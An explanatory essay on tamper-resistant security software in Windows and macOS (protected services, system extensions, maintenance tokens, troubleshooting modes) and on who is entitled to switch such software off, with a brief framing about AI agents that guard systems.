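# Security software built to resist being shut down, and what it suggests for AI agents that guard systems

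## What these programs protect, and from whom

Some software is built to keep running even when someone who controls the computer tries to stop it. There are three main kinds. Endpoint protection, much of which is now called endpoint detection and response (EDR), watches a computer for attacks, blocks them and reports them. Copy protection, often called digital rights management (DRM), limits how a buyer can copy or use a product such as a film or game. Anti-cheat software looks for cheating in online games. The makers of these programs have to plan for an opponent who can give the machine orders, either in person or remotely. AI agents that guard networks and other systems face the same problem, since an attacker who can switch off the agent doesn't need to get past it.

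### An intruder with an administrator's password

A town council might have a few dozen Windows computers. On each one, the operating system, Windows, starts programs, divides the memory among them and controls what each can access. Every program runs under an account. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that Windows attaches a security token to a program when it starts, and that the program's privileges depend on that token. A clerk's word processor can therefore open the clerk's documents and not much else. The council's technician has an administrator account, which can install and remove software, change settings for the whole machine and end programs that other people started.

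An administrator can also read an ordinary program's memory, alter it and insert new code into it. The Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich explains in *Inside the Windows Vista Kernel* (2008) that the program's owner has this full access, as do administrative accounts with a privilege meant for debugging. This access is useful to a technician repairing a broken program.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls everything else on the machine and enforces the rules about accounts. A driver is a program that runs inside the kernel, typically so that Windows can work with hardware such as a graphics card, and it often comes from an outside company. Drivers have the same privileges as the kernel, so a malicious one is very dangerous. It can change how the kernel behaves and so, in Russinovich's account, become virtually invisible. Software that hides this deep in a system is known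 as a rootkit. To make such attacks harder, 64-bit versions of Windows since Vista, released to the public in 2007, have by default refused drivers without a digital signature from a vetted developer. The signature shows who made the driver but does not guarantee that it has no flaws, and a flaw in an honestly made driver can give an intruder the same access as a malicious driver.

Now suppose an intruder has the technician's password and plans to use ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Stolen passwords are a common way in. The Center for Internet Security's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing for American state and local governments, calls Qilin the most prolific ransomware operation of 2025. The criminals who carry out its attacks, known as affiliates,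 usually get in through compromised remote-access credentials or unpatched devices at the edge of a network. Once the intruder logs in at the council, Windows gives the intruder's programs the technician's privileges.

Ransomware attackers have to get past endpoint protection. Encryption is hard to hide because ransomware has to change many files in a short time, and *EDR killers explained*, a study by the security company ESET of the tools attackers use against endpoint protection, describes it as very "noisy". An attacker could disguise the ransomware, but criminal groups produce new versions often and would have to test the disguise each time. Even a good disguise may fail, since a security product has several layers and one of them may recognise in memory what another missed on disk. Attackers mostly prefer a separate tool, an EDR killer, which stops or blinds the endpoint protection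 shortly before the encryption begins. ESET's researchers found that this keeps the ransomware simple and gives the criminals the short, reliable period without interference that they need.

An attacker can stop a security program from protecting a system without killing it, by suspending it or blocking its connection to the server that collects its reports. Here, *termination* means any act that ends a program's protective work: killing it, suspending it, uninstalling it, reconfiguring it or cutting it off from its server.

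Ransomware attackers disable security software before they encrypt files, but not at the start of an intrusion. According to the Center for Internet Security, Qilin's affiliates typically do it late, after they have obtained administrator privileges and moved through the network with the same remote management tools that technicians use. Symantec's *Warlock Ransomware Attackers Hit Water and Telecom Operators* (2026) reports that a group with links to China attacked at least four organisations in about two months, including a water utility and a telecommunications provider. Ron Reinfeld's *What happens when security tools go dark before the ransomware* (2026) gives the timeline for one victim, a critical infrastructure operator. The intruders got into a server on 22 July 2026, probably through a software flaw and without needing a password. Over the following week they mapped the network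 and added their own account to the administrator groups, apparently naming it to look like a routine service. In the early hours of 31 July they ran a tool against the security software on at least 40 machines within about two hours. The ransomware then reached at least 33 machines, appearing on each almost as soon as its protection was gone.

Reinfeld runs a security company, and the article recommends a kind of defence that does not depend on a surviving sensor, so its advice is not impartial. However, the sequence of events comes from the threat researchers' report and fits the pattern that ESET and the Center for Internet Security describe. Reinfeld is also right, whatever product one prefers, that a machine with no working sensor sends no alarms and so can look healthy to the people watching the console at night.

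### Privilege and authority

At the council, the intruder and the technician can give exactly the same commands, but only the technician is entitled to give them. *Privilege* is what the operating system lets an account or program do. *Authority* is what a person is entitled to do, whether or not the machine can detect it. The technician has both, because the council gave the technician the job and the account that goes with it. The intruder has only the privilege, gained by entering the right password.

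Someone can also have authority over the software without the technical access to change it. The council's chief executive may be entitled to have the security software removed from every computer in the building, but have an account that cannot change settings on any of them. The chief executive then has to ask the technician. Many organisations limit accounts this way on purpose, because an account with few privileges is less useful to a thief.

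A security program that obeys every administrator account will also obey an intruder who has stolen one. Stolen accounts are not rare, so the program cannot treat privilege as good enough evidence of authority. Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly exploiting the trusted identities on which organisations rely.

Microsoft originally designed its antivirus program, Defender, for an end user who was also the machine's administrator, as most people are at home, according to *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint in Depth* (Graves, Anich and Huijbregts, 2023). That user could turn Defender off in various ways, even though Windows already protected the running program. Ransomware gangs took advantage of this. In 2019 Microsoft introduced a setting called tamper protection, a term that now covers any features that stop others from ending or altering a security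 program. Where a business managed the setting centrally, a local administrator could no longer change it. Microsoft (2019) said this would prevent malicious programs and people from overriding the setting on the machine.

An honest technician at the same keyboard lost the ability to shut the software down as well, and had to use the central console. This makes sense for most organisations, because one console is easier to guard than a thousand laptops. But the console has its own administrators, and an intruder can steal their accounts. Moving the privilege to the console makes it less likely that someone without authority will get it, but still possible.

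### Whom each kind of program resists

Endpoint protection protects a machine's owner against intruders. The owner buys it, wants it to be hard to stop, and suffers if it stops at the wrong moment. In an office the owner is the employer, and the person at the keyboard may have no say, but there is seldom doubt that the intruder is in the wrong. The practical difficulty is that the program must refuse an order to stop from an intruder using an administrator's account, yet accept one from people entitled to give it.

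Copy protection defends a publisher, such as a film studio or a software company, against its own customers, who might copy the product or use it in ways that the licence forbids. The customer usually owns the computer and legitimately has an administrator account on it. Microsoft faced this problem when it wanted Windows computers to play high-definition films. A studio could have some confidence that nobody would get at its films inside a sealed player, but a personal computer lets its owner look inside any program. Directions on Microsoft's *Vista Adds New Protection for Digital Media* (2005), an analyst's report from before Vista's release, explained that Microsoft needed content owners to trust a Windows PC as much as they trusted closed consumer devices.

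The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, looked at the same plans from the buyer's side. It warned that Microsoft, copyright holders and the companies that license copy protection would be able to grant or revoke permission "to use your own computer". Authority is in dispute here because the publisher has a legal claim over the film, the buyer has one over the machine, and both claims apply to the same hardware whenever the film plays. An intruder at the town council has no comparable claim.

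Anti-cheat software protects a game company and its other players from the player whose computer it runs on. Part of an online game runs on each player's machine, and a player with an administrator account can alter that part, for instance to see opponents through walls. The anti-cheat program looks for signs of such changes and may inspect other programs on the computer to find them. The player is again a customer with a legitimate account. But unlike a buyer who copies a film at home, a player who cheats spoils the game for other customers while they are playing it. So even a player who dislikes the inspection has a reason to want it on everyone else's machine.

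These interests can conflict on one computer. The Windows researcher Alex Ionescu pointed out in *Why Protected Processes Are A Bad Idea* that Vista's protection for film playback also kept out Warden, the program the online game *World of Warcraft* used to catch cheats. Virus scanners that read other programs' memory had the same problem. They could do little except skip a protected program and assume it was a harmless media player.

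### From film playback to anti-malware

That shield links the history of copy protection to that of endpoint protection. Vista introduced the *protected process*, a program that the kernel shields from other programs, including those an administrator runs. Russinovich ties it directly to the licensing standard for high-definition formats such as Blu-ray, which required safeguards against the capture of films during playback. Administrators' ordinary access would have exposed both the film and the keys that unlock it, so it was incompatible with those safeguards. Microsoft's *Protected Media Path*, which describes the wider playback system, adds that a compromised component would lose its trusted status until a newer version replaced it.

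An administrator could not read or change the memory of Vista's protected processes but could still suspend or end them. This was enough for copy protection, because a buyer who ended the player in the middle of a film also ended the film. The playback program could also check with the kernel whether any unsigned code was running there, and unlock premium content only if there was none. Endpoint protection has nothing similar to withhold, so stopping it gives an intruder what they want.

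Makers of anti-malware software, the broader class of products that find and remove malicious programs, had meanwhile been building their own defences. An ordinary program outside the kernel did much of the software's work, detecting threats and downloading descriptions of new ones. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* calls this program a "single point of failure" and says the vendors' home-made defences were complicated, prone to error and never foolproof. Windows also had some older safeguards to keep important programs from being ended. Ionescu, in *The Evolution of Protected Processes Part 2*, recalls that Windows 2000 recognised certain system programs by name, so malware began using one of those names. A later version let a program be marked as critical, so that ending it crashed the machine, but malware could claim that status too.

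In 2013 Windows 8.1 opened a variant of the protected process to anti-malware vendors. The variant still protected a program's memory, and it relied on digital signatures, which are much harder to fake than a name. Unlike Vista's version, it also prevented administrators from stopping a protected anti-malware program by the usual means. Ionescu thinks Microsoft had to share the feature with its competitors because, after the antitrust cases against it in Europe and the United States, it could hardly have kept the protection for Defender alone. He is an outsider, but his reading of the company's motives is plausible.

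Ionescu had disliked the original scheme and welcomed the new one. In CrowdStrike's *The Evolution of Protected Processes* (2013), he wrote that protected processes were now helping to protect users "instead of doing the bidding of the MPAA", the trade association of the big American film studios. Although the purpose had changed, the kernel still blocked an administrator. In 2007 that administrator was most likely a customer who owned the computer, while in 2013 Microsoft had in mind an intruder who had taken it over. The kernel receives the same kind of request from each and has no separate evidence of who is entitled to make it.

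Microsoft could not make anti-malware programs impossible to stop, because vendors have to update them and owners sometimes have to remove them. Its instructions therefore require a protected program to stop itself on a request from its own installer, and tell vendors to make sure that only trusted callers can trigger this. This is an *authorised stop*, a way for those entitled to use the software to switch it off. Windows provides the protection, but the vendor has to decide whom to trust. The technician, the chief executive, the vendor and the person who bought the machine all have some claim to be trusted, and an intruder will try to pass for one of them. Anyone who builds a program like this, or gives an AI agent the same job, has to settle when it should refuse to stop and who makes that decision.

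## How a program is made hard to stop

An administrator can end an ordinary Windows program at any time. A program *resists termination* when the same act, by someone with the same privilege, fails to end its protective work or ends it only for a while. Resistance therefore always depends on the act and the opponent. A security program may survive every attempt to kill it and still be useless once an intruder blocks its connection to the server. Another may resist someone using a clerk's account but shut down immediately for someone using a technician's. Calling a product tamper-proof therefore tells a buyer little unless the vendor also specifies which acts it withstands and who might attempt them.

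Five different properties often go under the one name of tamper protection:

- *Refusal*: the attempt to stop the program fails.
- *Restoration*: the program stops, and a second program starts it again.
- *Persistence*: the program comes back after a restart of the machine, or even after someone reinstalls the operating system.
- *Concealment*: nobody can stop the program because nobody can find it.
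- *Tamper evidence*: the attempt succeeds, but someone else learns of it.

The list includes tamper evidence because vendors often supply it with the other properties, sometimes in the same setting. It is not strictly a form of resistance, because the protection still ends.

### An example of each

Microsoft's Defender for the Mac can be set either to refuse tampering or to allow and record it. Microsoft's *Protect macOS security settings with tamper protection* describes a "block" mode, in which Defender rejects commands to stop it and attempts to uninstall it or alter its files. In "audit" mode, a user can uninstall it or change its files, and Defender records the action. Audit is the default after installation unless the organisation's settings call for blocking. Audit mode lets an organisation remove a broken copy quickly, but an intruder can remove the program too, and the security team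 has to notice the record and act on it. The record also has to be available outside the Mac, because an intruder with enough privilege might delete the log Defender keeps there. Defender therefore also reports the events to the security team's online tools.

Jamf, which sells management and security software for Macs, uses restoration to protect its security product, Jamf Protect. If a user disables the product while its tamper prevention is on, a scheduled repair that runs every 15 minutes starts it again, according to *System extension changes in macOS Sequoia* (Buffington and Bien, 2024). If the repair works, the product is off for at most 15 minutes, but that may be long enough for an attacker, as the July 2026 attack on the infrastructure operator suggests. Restoration also depends on the repair program, which an attacker can try to stop first.

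Firmware, the built-in software that runs before Windows starts, can restore a security program that has been removed. The company Absolute says its firmware component is in more than 600 million devices from close to 30 manufacturers, including many laptops. The component stays inactive until a customer installs Absolute's agent, a small Windows program that reports the laptop's location and condition and lets the owner lock or wipe it remotely. From then on, the component checks that the agent is present and reinstalls it if it is missing, even after someone has replaced the hard drive.

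Absolute's marketing calls the connection "unbreakable". The computer manufacturer Dell confirms in *What is Absolute* that a firmware setting on its machines contacts Absolute's server and reinstalls the agent if someone wipes the computer or uninstalls the program. The uninstall works but doesn't last, so this is not refusal. A customer who wants the agent permanently removed has to send Absolute a request, and Absolute's *How our technology works*, written for home customers, promises that only the authorised user can remove it. Dell adds that Absolute can repair or reinstall other programs that an administrator has chosen, which is restoration, so one product can have several of these properties at once.

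The best-known case of concealment by a security company involved a folder rather than a running program. Symantec's Norton SystemWorks kept copies of deleted files in a folder that it hid from Windows' ordinary file-listing functions. SC Magazine reported that Symantec hid the folder to keep users from deleting the copies by accident. But virus scanners might not look there either, so malware could have hidden in it. Symantec rated the risk as low but released a fix in January 2006. In an article hosted by Microsoft (2006), Mark Russinovich called the technique rootkit-like and asked whether anyone ever has a justifiable reason to use it. The same question applies to hidden programs, because hiding a program from attackers may also hide it from its owner and the owner's other security tools.

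### The Windows protected service

Refusing to be stopped is the hardest of these properties to achieve against an administrator. Windows achieves it for anti-malware software by starting it before other companies' software can run.

Microsoft's *Early launch antimalware* describes how, around 2012, attackers were writing rootkits that started during boot, before security software was ready for them. Vendors responded with "system hacks" that Windows did not support and that could make a computer unstable. Windows 8 gave them a supported method, the early-launch driver, which the kernel starts before any other company's software. This driver classifies each later driver as good, bad or unknown, and the kernel decides whether to start it. By default, Windows starts good and unknown drivers but not those known to be bad. An administrator can change this policy, for instance to block unknown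 drivers too. Microsoft expects the vendor's ordinary software to take over blocking malware after this stage.

Microsoft accepts such a driver only from members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for anti-malware companies with a good reputation in the industry. Once the driver passes certification tests, Microsoft must also sign it before Windows will load it early.

In Windows 8.1, the early-launch driver gained a second function: helping Windows verify the vendor's main program. This program is a *service*, which Windows runs in the background without a window. Under Microsoft's instructions, the vendor first signs the service with a digital certificate, which lets Windows check who made a file and whether anyone has altered it. The vendor then places a hash of the certificate, a short fingerprint that identifies it, inside the early-launch driver.

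When the computer boots, Windows reads the fingerprint from the driver, validates it and registers the service. An installer can also trigger this without a restart, although Microsoft strongly recommends restarting. When Windows starts the service, its signature checker compares the service's certificate with the registered one, and if they match, the kernel runs the service as a protected process. If the installer skipped the registration, the service cannot start as a protected process.

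Once the service is running, it can load only code with a Windows signature or the vendor's. As with any protected process, unprotected programs cannot insert code into it or write to its memory. Windows also prevents the service from loading several of Windows' script engines, presumably because a script could introduce unsigned instructions. The service can start helper programs with the same protection if the vendor signed them with the same certificate. A program with a graphical interface cannot have this protection, so the product's interface has to run as a separate, unprotected program.

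Windows lets an administrator start this service and view its settings, but not stop it. At the town council, neither the technician nor an intruder with the technician's password could stop it from the list of services. Kaspersky, a security company, uses this arrangement in a product for cash machines and similar specialised computers, and the installer adds the early-launch driver automatically.

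The chain of signatures also keeps an intruder from claiming the protection. An intruder can write a program and ask Windows to treat it as protected, or replace the vendor's service with an altered copy. Neither would carry a signature that matches a registered certificate, and only a driver signed by Microsoft can register a new certificate.

For this reason, Microsoft has to limit which programs get the protection. In *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn't terminate my custom service?*, Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen (2026) describes a customer who had to keep an ordinary service running on its servers and wanted to stop users from ending it with anti-malware software. Chen answered that Windows could not offer this, because malware would immediately use it too. Anti-malware software also has parts in the kernel, so even if it could not end the service, it could keep the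 service from getting any processor time. Chen could only suggest asking each anti-malware vendor for an exception, perhaps based on a signature, and accepting the risk that malware might pose as the excepted service.

Anti-malware software can therefore stop ordinary programs and block an administrator's attempts to shut it down. This arrangement makes sense only if the software deserves that power, and Windows relies on Microsoft's vetting of the vendors to ensure this.

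### Who can end the protection

An administrator cannot remove the protection from outside the service, because Windows does not let unprotected programs change a protected service's configuration. Before the uninstaller can remove the product's files, the service has to mark itself as unprotected. Before an update, the service has to stop itself at its installer's request. In both cases, the administrator depends on the vendor's code to carry out the step.

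Microsoft's instructions allow only trusted callers to use the authorised stop, but do not define which callers are trusted. The vendor can base that decision on a signature, a password, a one-time token or an order from a central console.

Leaving the choice to the vendor is sensible up to a point. Windows can identify the account that sent a request, but it cannot detect that the council dismissed one technician on Friday and hired another on Monday. A vendor with a console at the customer's head office has a better chance of finding out. However, the kernel's protection is then only as good as the vendor's check. If a programming error lets an untrusted request through, the service will stop itself, and Windows will not prevent this because Microsoft designed it to let the service stop itself.

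A protected service can also fail in the opposite way, by freezing or rejecting a genuine request, which leaves the owner with no ordinary way to remove its protection. Microsoft lets a kernel debugger, a specialist tool for examining the kernel from outside, access a protected service, but few town councils have someone who could use it.

### What Microsoft promises against an administrator

Microsoft's instructions to vendors state that even administrators cannot stop a protected service, but the company promises less in its security policy. *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, sets out which kinds of flaw Microsoft intends to repair with security updates. It lists Protected Process Light, the technical name for this type of protection, as a "defense-in-depth" feature, meaning one that adds some security without being a robust barrier. The protection's stated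 goal is to keep out programs that run without an administrator's privileges. If someone finds a way around it, Microsoft does not promise a security update, although it may deal with the problem in a later version of Windows.

Under the same policy, there is no security boundary between administrators and the kernel, because Microsoft treats a computer's security as the administrator's responsibility. An administrator may turn off its protections or remove updates that repair flaws.

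The Windows kernel rejects an administrator's request to stop a protected Windows service. But an administrator can also install drivers, and code running in the kernel can change the rules that protect the service. Windows requires drivers to be signed, which makes this harder but not impossible.

Microsoft argues that such bypasses deserve a low priority because they pose no direct risk alone. An attacker must first have broken through a real security boundary or tricked someone into letting them in. This argument is reasonable for many features but weak for endpoint protection, because ransomware crews usually have administrator privileges by the time they turn to the security software, and the protected process may be the next obstacle they face. Still, it's hard to see how Microsoft could offer a firm guarantee against administrators, since the administrator is often the machine's owner,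 who would be shut out too.

### How macOS does it

Apple restricts root, the most powerful account on a Mac, which once had no limits. Apple's *Learn how System Integrity Protection protects Mac* explains that software used to gain root access whenever a user entered an administrator's name and password to install it, and could then overwrite any system file or app. System Integrity Protection, which Apple introduced in 2015, stops root from modifying protected parts of the system. Apple (2015) put the switch for this protection in Recovery, a small separate system that the user starts in place of macOS. The setting covers the whole machine and survives a fresh installation of macOS.

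Security products benefit from this through *system extensions*, which Apple introduced in 2019. A system extension adds features to macOS but runs outside the kernel, with only the privileges it needs. According to Apple's developer talk *Build an Endpoint Security app* (2020), System Integrity Protection guards a security extension's files from the moment of installation, and even root cannot unload the extension. It can also start before any other third-party apps, much as an early-launch driver does on Windows. Apple controls entry here too, because the developer needs special permission from Apple. The user must then approve the extension and give it access to the whole disk, unless an organisation has granted both approvals centrally.

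A security product of this kind can have macOS hold certain operations, such as opening a file, until the product approves them. Each request has a deadline. If the product misses it, macOS ends the product, lets the operation go ahead, and restarts the product. So macOS can end the product even though root cannot. Apple evidently preferred a brief lapse in protection to a computer that freezes while it waits for an answer, and that choice helps an attacker whenever a security product is slow.

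The larger difference from Windows is in how extensions are removed. Many organisations run their Macs through a device management service, which sends settings to every machine from one place. Apple's *System extensions in macOS* explains that such a service can let an extension load without asking the user, prevent users from approving others, or unload an extension by withdrawing its configuration. Apple's *SystemExtensions*, the technical reference for these settings, states that since macOS 11.3, withdrawing the permission for an active extension deactivates it. On a Mac without central management, macOS asks for an administrator's authorisation before it loads or unloads an extension.

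As Apple describes these routes, neither requires approval from the vendor's program. Windows leaves it to the vendor to provide an authorised way to stop the program, whereas macOS has one built in and gives control of it to whoever manages the machine. A Mac owner is therefore less exposed to a faulty check or frozen service in the vendor's software. But anyone who steals an account on the device management service can remove the protection from every Mac it controls, and the security product has no check of its own to prevent this.

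Apple can also change the rules for everyone, as it did in 2024. Until then, macOS hid system extensions from users, and those installed by an organisation were difficult for users to remove. Buffington and Bien, who tested a preliminary version of macOS 15, found that users with administrator accounts could now switch extensions off in System Settings, even on Macs with a profile that had previously prevented it. Apple supplied new settings to make an extension non-removable, but each organisation had to send them out to its Macs. An Apple support engineer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that in macOS 15.2 the command-line tool for managing extensions still could not uninstall one while System Integrity Protection was on. According to the tool's message, Apple would lift this restriction "in the near future". Security vendors that rely on the platform to make their software hard to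 stop have to keep up with such changes, and so do their customers.

### Protection by the platform and self-defence

Before Windows offered protected services, anti-malware vendors had to defend their programs themselves, and some still do. Datto's *Understanding EDR and AV tamper protection* compares two of the company's products, an antivirus program with an early-launch driver and an EDR program without one. An administrator can end the EDR program or set it not to start after the next reboot. Without the platform's help, the most it can do, according to Datto, is notice that it has stopped and start again. Datto recommends installing both products because the antivirus program can extend its protection to the EDR program. The company profits from that advice, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own EDR program.

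A more basic difficulty with self-defence is that Windows itself does many things to a running program, and some of them look much like an attack. The program must recognise and allow each of these operations, or the computer will misbehave, and it must block everything else, or an attacker will get in. Microsoft identified this problem when it described the vendors' own methods as error-prone. The kernel has an easier task because it can identify its own operations. It also has more privileges than the administrator's programs, whereas a self-defending program outside the kernel has only the same privileges as its attacker. Microsoft is not a neutral judge, since it owns Windows and sells a competing security product, but this part of its argument is sound.

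Some researchers looked to malware for better methods of self-defence because it had become so good at surviving removal. Pan (2018), in *Using Malware's Self-Defence Mechanism to Harden Defence and Remediation Tools*, proposed that security tools copy malware's techniques, such as hiding, keeping spare copies and repairing damaged settings. Pan built a small program to test three of these ideas against a standard security testing tool. In the first trial, the program turned a disabled firewall back on, but only after a person pressed a button. In the second, it monitored a system setting and restored it after the tool changed it. In the third, it disguised its identity so that the tool could no longer find it and shut it down.

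All three trials succeeded, but they prove little. Pan used no real malware and ran the tests on Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. A disguise that defeats a tool looking for one known name may not defeat a person who looks for something else. The trials also covered only restoration and concealment. A protected service rejects attempts to stop it, which neither technique does, and Windows had offered vendors a supported way to do this for about five years by the time the paper appeared. Pan's list of techniques worth borrowing also included disabling system tools that malware might use, but the owner of the machine might need those tools too.

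Security programs still need to defend themselves even when the platform protects them. Microsoft Defender for the Mac adds its own tamper protection to what macOS provides, and Microsoft's instructions show that it faces the old difficulty of blocking tampering while allowing legitimate changes. It has to let macOS install an upgrade, after checking that the upgrade is genuine, and let the device management service replace its settings. It also has to let security staff restart it on many Macs at once, which they usually do by sending out a script. Defender permits the restart when the script comes from either of two common management products, Jamf and Microsoft's own Intune, but blocks it when someone sitting at the Mac runs the identical script.

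Organisations that use a different management product have to add an exception themselves, which Microsoft allows only through central management, not on the Mac itself. Microsoft urges them to define the exception as narrowly as possible, because a loose one would let other programs stop Defender too. With such an exception in place, the council's technician could use a script to restart Defender from the management console, but the same script would not work if the technician ran it at the Mac. Defender authorises a command based on the route it arrives by, so an intruder with access to the management console could restart Defender too.

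## Who may switch it off

Organisations sometimes need to stop their security software because it slows a computer down, blocks a program that staff use, or has to make room for another vendor's product. Netwrix's *Protect the Client from Unauthorized Uninstallation* advises customers to leave the company's tamper protection off during trials and troubleshooting, because it can block the access that diagnosis requires. Windows leaves it to a protected service to end its own protection, so each vendor has to decide what a person must provide before the service will stop.

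PCI DSS, a security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, bars users from disabling or altering anti-malware software unless there is a legitimate technical need and management has documented and authorised the change "on a case-by-case basis for a limited time period" (WithPCI, *5.3.5 Anti-malware mechanisms cannot be disabled or altered by users*). The rule applies to businesses, though, and does not specify how a program on a laptop could verify management's decision.

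### Why an administrator's account is not enough

The argument for asking for more than an administrator's account runs as follows:

1. Intruders often have administrator privileges by the time they attack the security software.
2. A computer cannot tell such an intruder from the real administrator by privilege alone.
3. Software that obeys every administrator therefore obeys the intruder as well.
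4. So an authorised stop has to require some proof that the intruder lacks.

Nobody has a good figure for how often intruders hold these privileges. Sophos (2026), a security company, traced 67% of the incidents it investigated in the previous year to attacks on identity, such as those using stolen passwords or exploiting weak login checks, but a stolen account may belong to a clerk who lacks these privileges.

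In two published cases, attackers who turned off security software must already have had far-reaching privileges. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who disabled parts of Defender before a ransomware attack by using Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to an organisation's computers. The security company ThreatDown describes a customer whose protection blocked the Medusa gang's ransomware, after which the gang disabled the protection across the network with a tool that IT departments use to install software. Vendors choose which cases to publish, so these don't show how often this happens. The frequency matters little here, though, because Windows already prevents an intruder with an ordinary user's account from stopping the software. The authorised way to switch it off therefore matters mainly when the intruder has an administrator's account. Sophos' *Putting the dampener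 on tamperers* accordingly says that tamper protection "must assume that attackers have administrative rights".

Privileges alone cannot distinguish a real administrator from an attacker who has gained the same ones, but a security program may have other evidence, such as the time, the place of the login and the nature of the request. In the Group Policy case, the attempt to weaken Defender raised a tampering alert, and Microsoft reports that its automatic defences then stopped the attack. The settings had arrived through a channel that real administrators use, but administrators seldom turn off several protections at once. They occasionally do, for instance when they replace one security product with another. Unusual behaviour is therefore a good reason to raise an alarm or delay a request, but it cannot establish who made the request.

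A vendor could also compromise by having the program obey an administrator but report the shutdown, as Defender does in audit mode on the Mac, or wait an hour before it stops. A report helps only if someone reads it in time, and the July 2026 attack on an infrastructure operator came in the early hours. A delay would give the defenders more time, but it would also hold up a technician whose security software had just frozen the payroll system. Neither option would do much against a ransomware crew working at night, but either might suit a firm too small to have anyone who could keep a separate password.

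A password on the authorised stop closes the easy way to switch the software off. An intruder can still try to go through the kernel, a route Microsoft does not promise to close to administrators, but that takes a special tool and risks setting off an alarm.

The proof must also be something that access to the administrator's account does not provide. If the technician uses one password for both the computer and the security software, an intruder who steals it can get into both. ThreatDown names password reuse and turning off tamper protection as the two biggest misconfigurations in its incident data. The company sells the product and gives no counts, but it would gain little by inventing these two mistakes.

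### Passwords and tokens

Sophos gives the most detailed account of what its software blocks. With tamper protection on, nobody at the computer can stop the product's processes or services, change its threat-protection settings, or delete its files. The software also blocks uninstalling and reinstalling, and even Sophos's own installers cannot upgrade or downgrade it without authorisation. Sophos says it takes this care because updates and reinstallations can leave a gap in protection, which attackers look for.

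To lift these restrictions at the computer, a person needs a password specific to that device. Sophos Central, the company's online console (which the reseller Avanet now calls Sophos Fusion), generates the password. It shows the password only to people with a suitable security role who have logged in with a second factor, such as a passkey or an authenticator app. Neither the computer's administrator nor the administrator of the whole Windows network can override this, because Sophos does not want accounts used for routine IT work to control security as well.

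That separation is easier to arrange in a large company than at the town council, where one technician probably does both jobs. The technician can still keep two accounts, but if they save both passwords in the same browser, an intruder who gets into the browser gets both passwords.

CrowdStrike, also a security company, lets a technician remove its software without access to the console. CrowdStrike's *How to use Uninstall Protection for the Falcon Agent* describes a *maintenance token*, a code that works once, on one device. A colleague with the "Maintenance Manager" role looks up the token in the console and gives it to the technician. A thief who intercepts the token can remove the software from only that device, and only if the technician hasn't already used the token.

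Organisations with thousands of computers may find managing a separate token for each one tedious. Dell's *How to Manage the CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor Maintenance Token* explains that a whole group of devices can share one unchanging token, and warns customers never to give that token directly to an end user. If it leaks, every machine in the group is exposed. While the shared token is in force, the console does not reveal individual ones. Giving a reason for viewing a token in the console is optional, so the record may show who viewed it but not why.

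SentinelOne, a competitor, provides two ways to remove its software. According to *Spotlight*, a guide from the reseller Cyber Vigilance, the person at the computer can request online verification, which a colleague approves in the console, or enter a passphrase that the console has stored for that machine. Online verification lets the colleague ask questions before deciding. The passphrase works without a connection, but anyone who has it can remove the software, even if the colleague would have refused.

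SentinelOne's *Protection Against Local Upgrade Technique Described in Aon Research* says that, by default, customers need a passphrase to install or uninstall the software. In 2025, after outside researchers found a way to misuse the upgrade process, the company added a setting that also requires a console administrator to approve any upgrade started outside the console.

### Central management and Defender

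Microsoft's design for organisations relies more on a management console than on a password. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* lists what tamper protection keeps running: virus protection, real-time scanning, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and updates. Only the security team can change the tamper protection setting itself, from Microsoft's Defender portal or a device management service such as Intune.

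Settings that arrive by other routes have no effect on the locked features. Defender ignores those sent through Group Policy, which Microsoft considers easier to tamper with than its newer management services. This can mislead honest staff, because a change may appear to succeed even though tamper protection has blocked it. The council's technician could believe for weeks that a setting was off when it was on. Microsoft hides the failure because other management tools might stop working if they received an error.

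An organisation can have several consoles, and their settings may conflict. According to Microsoft's FAQ, a policy in Intune can exempt certain devices even when the security team has turned tamper protection on for everyone in the Defender portal. So whoever runs device management can undo the security team's decision. The organisation may want this, but it has to know which console takes precedence before it can say who holds the authority.

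### How much a stop covers and how long it lasts

In 2022 Microsoft introduced *troubleshooting mode*, which lets a technician temporarily change a locked setting. According to Microsoft, at launch the console issued a single-use command for one device, and the mode lasted three hours. It now lasts four hours, with a maximum of eight hours a day for each device, and the console can also turn it on for a group of devices.

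In the current version, someone with permission to manage security settings starts the mode in the Defender portal, and it takes up to 15 minutes to reach the computer. A local administrator can then change settings that are normally locked, including tamper protection, but still cannot turn off or uninstall the antivirus program. Windows notifies the user when the mode begins and ends. Defender saves a copy of its settings at the start and another just before the end, and the portal records both times. The old settings return after four hours.

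Switching the software off through troubleshooting mode takes two accounts. The person in the portal can only allow changes for a limited time, and the local administrator has to make them. At the council, both accounts may belong to the same technician. In a bigger organisation, an intruder would have to steal both.

Sophos sets a similar limit. According to its *Turn off Tamper Protection*, someone with the device's password can override the console's policy for up to four hours, after which protection returns automatically. WithSecure, another vendor, lets the administrator of its console release one device for a chosen time, according to a company support article.

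Time limits work well against forgetfulness. If a technician turns off protection to install a printer driver and then goes home, the computer is exposed for an evening rather than a year. Time limits do less against an intruder, because four hours is about twice as long as the July 2026 attackers needed. Restricting the release to one device helps more, since ransomware crews want many machines at once. But console administrators can usually avoid that restriction, and Sophos Central has a single switch that turns off tamper protection on all of a customer's computers.

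### What happens if nobody chooses

A council with one technician may never open the settings page, so whether it has any protection from tampering depends on the vendor's default. WithSecure originally shipped tamper protection switched off. On 19 October 2022, the company began turning it on for new profiles (groups of settings) because it was seeing more attacks that tried to uninstall its product or kill its processes before infecting a device.

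For existing customers, WithSecure switched the protection on where nobody had ever changed the setting. Where an administrator had changed it, the company left it alone because it had "no idea why you've chosen your current setting". Customers whose tools needed to stop the product's services could keep using them. This seems a fair way to treat an administrator's authority, since the vendor made the choice only where no administrator had. Its weakness is that protection also stayed off where an administrator had switched it off years earlier for an afternoon's work.

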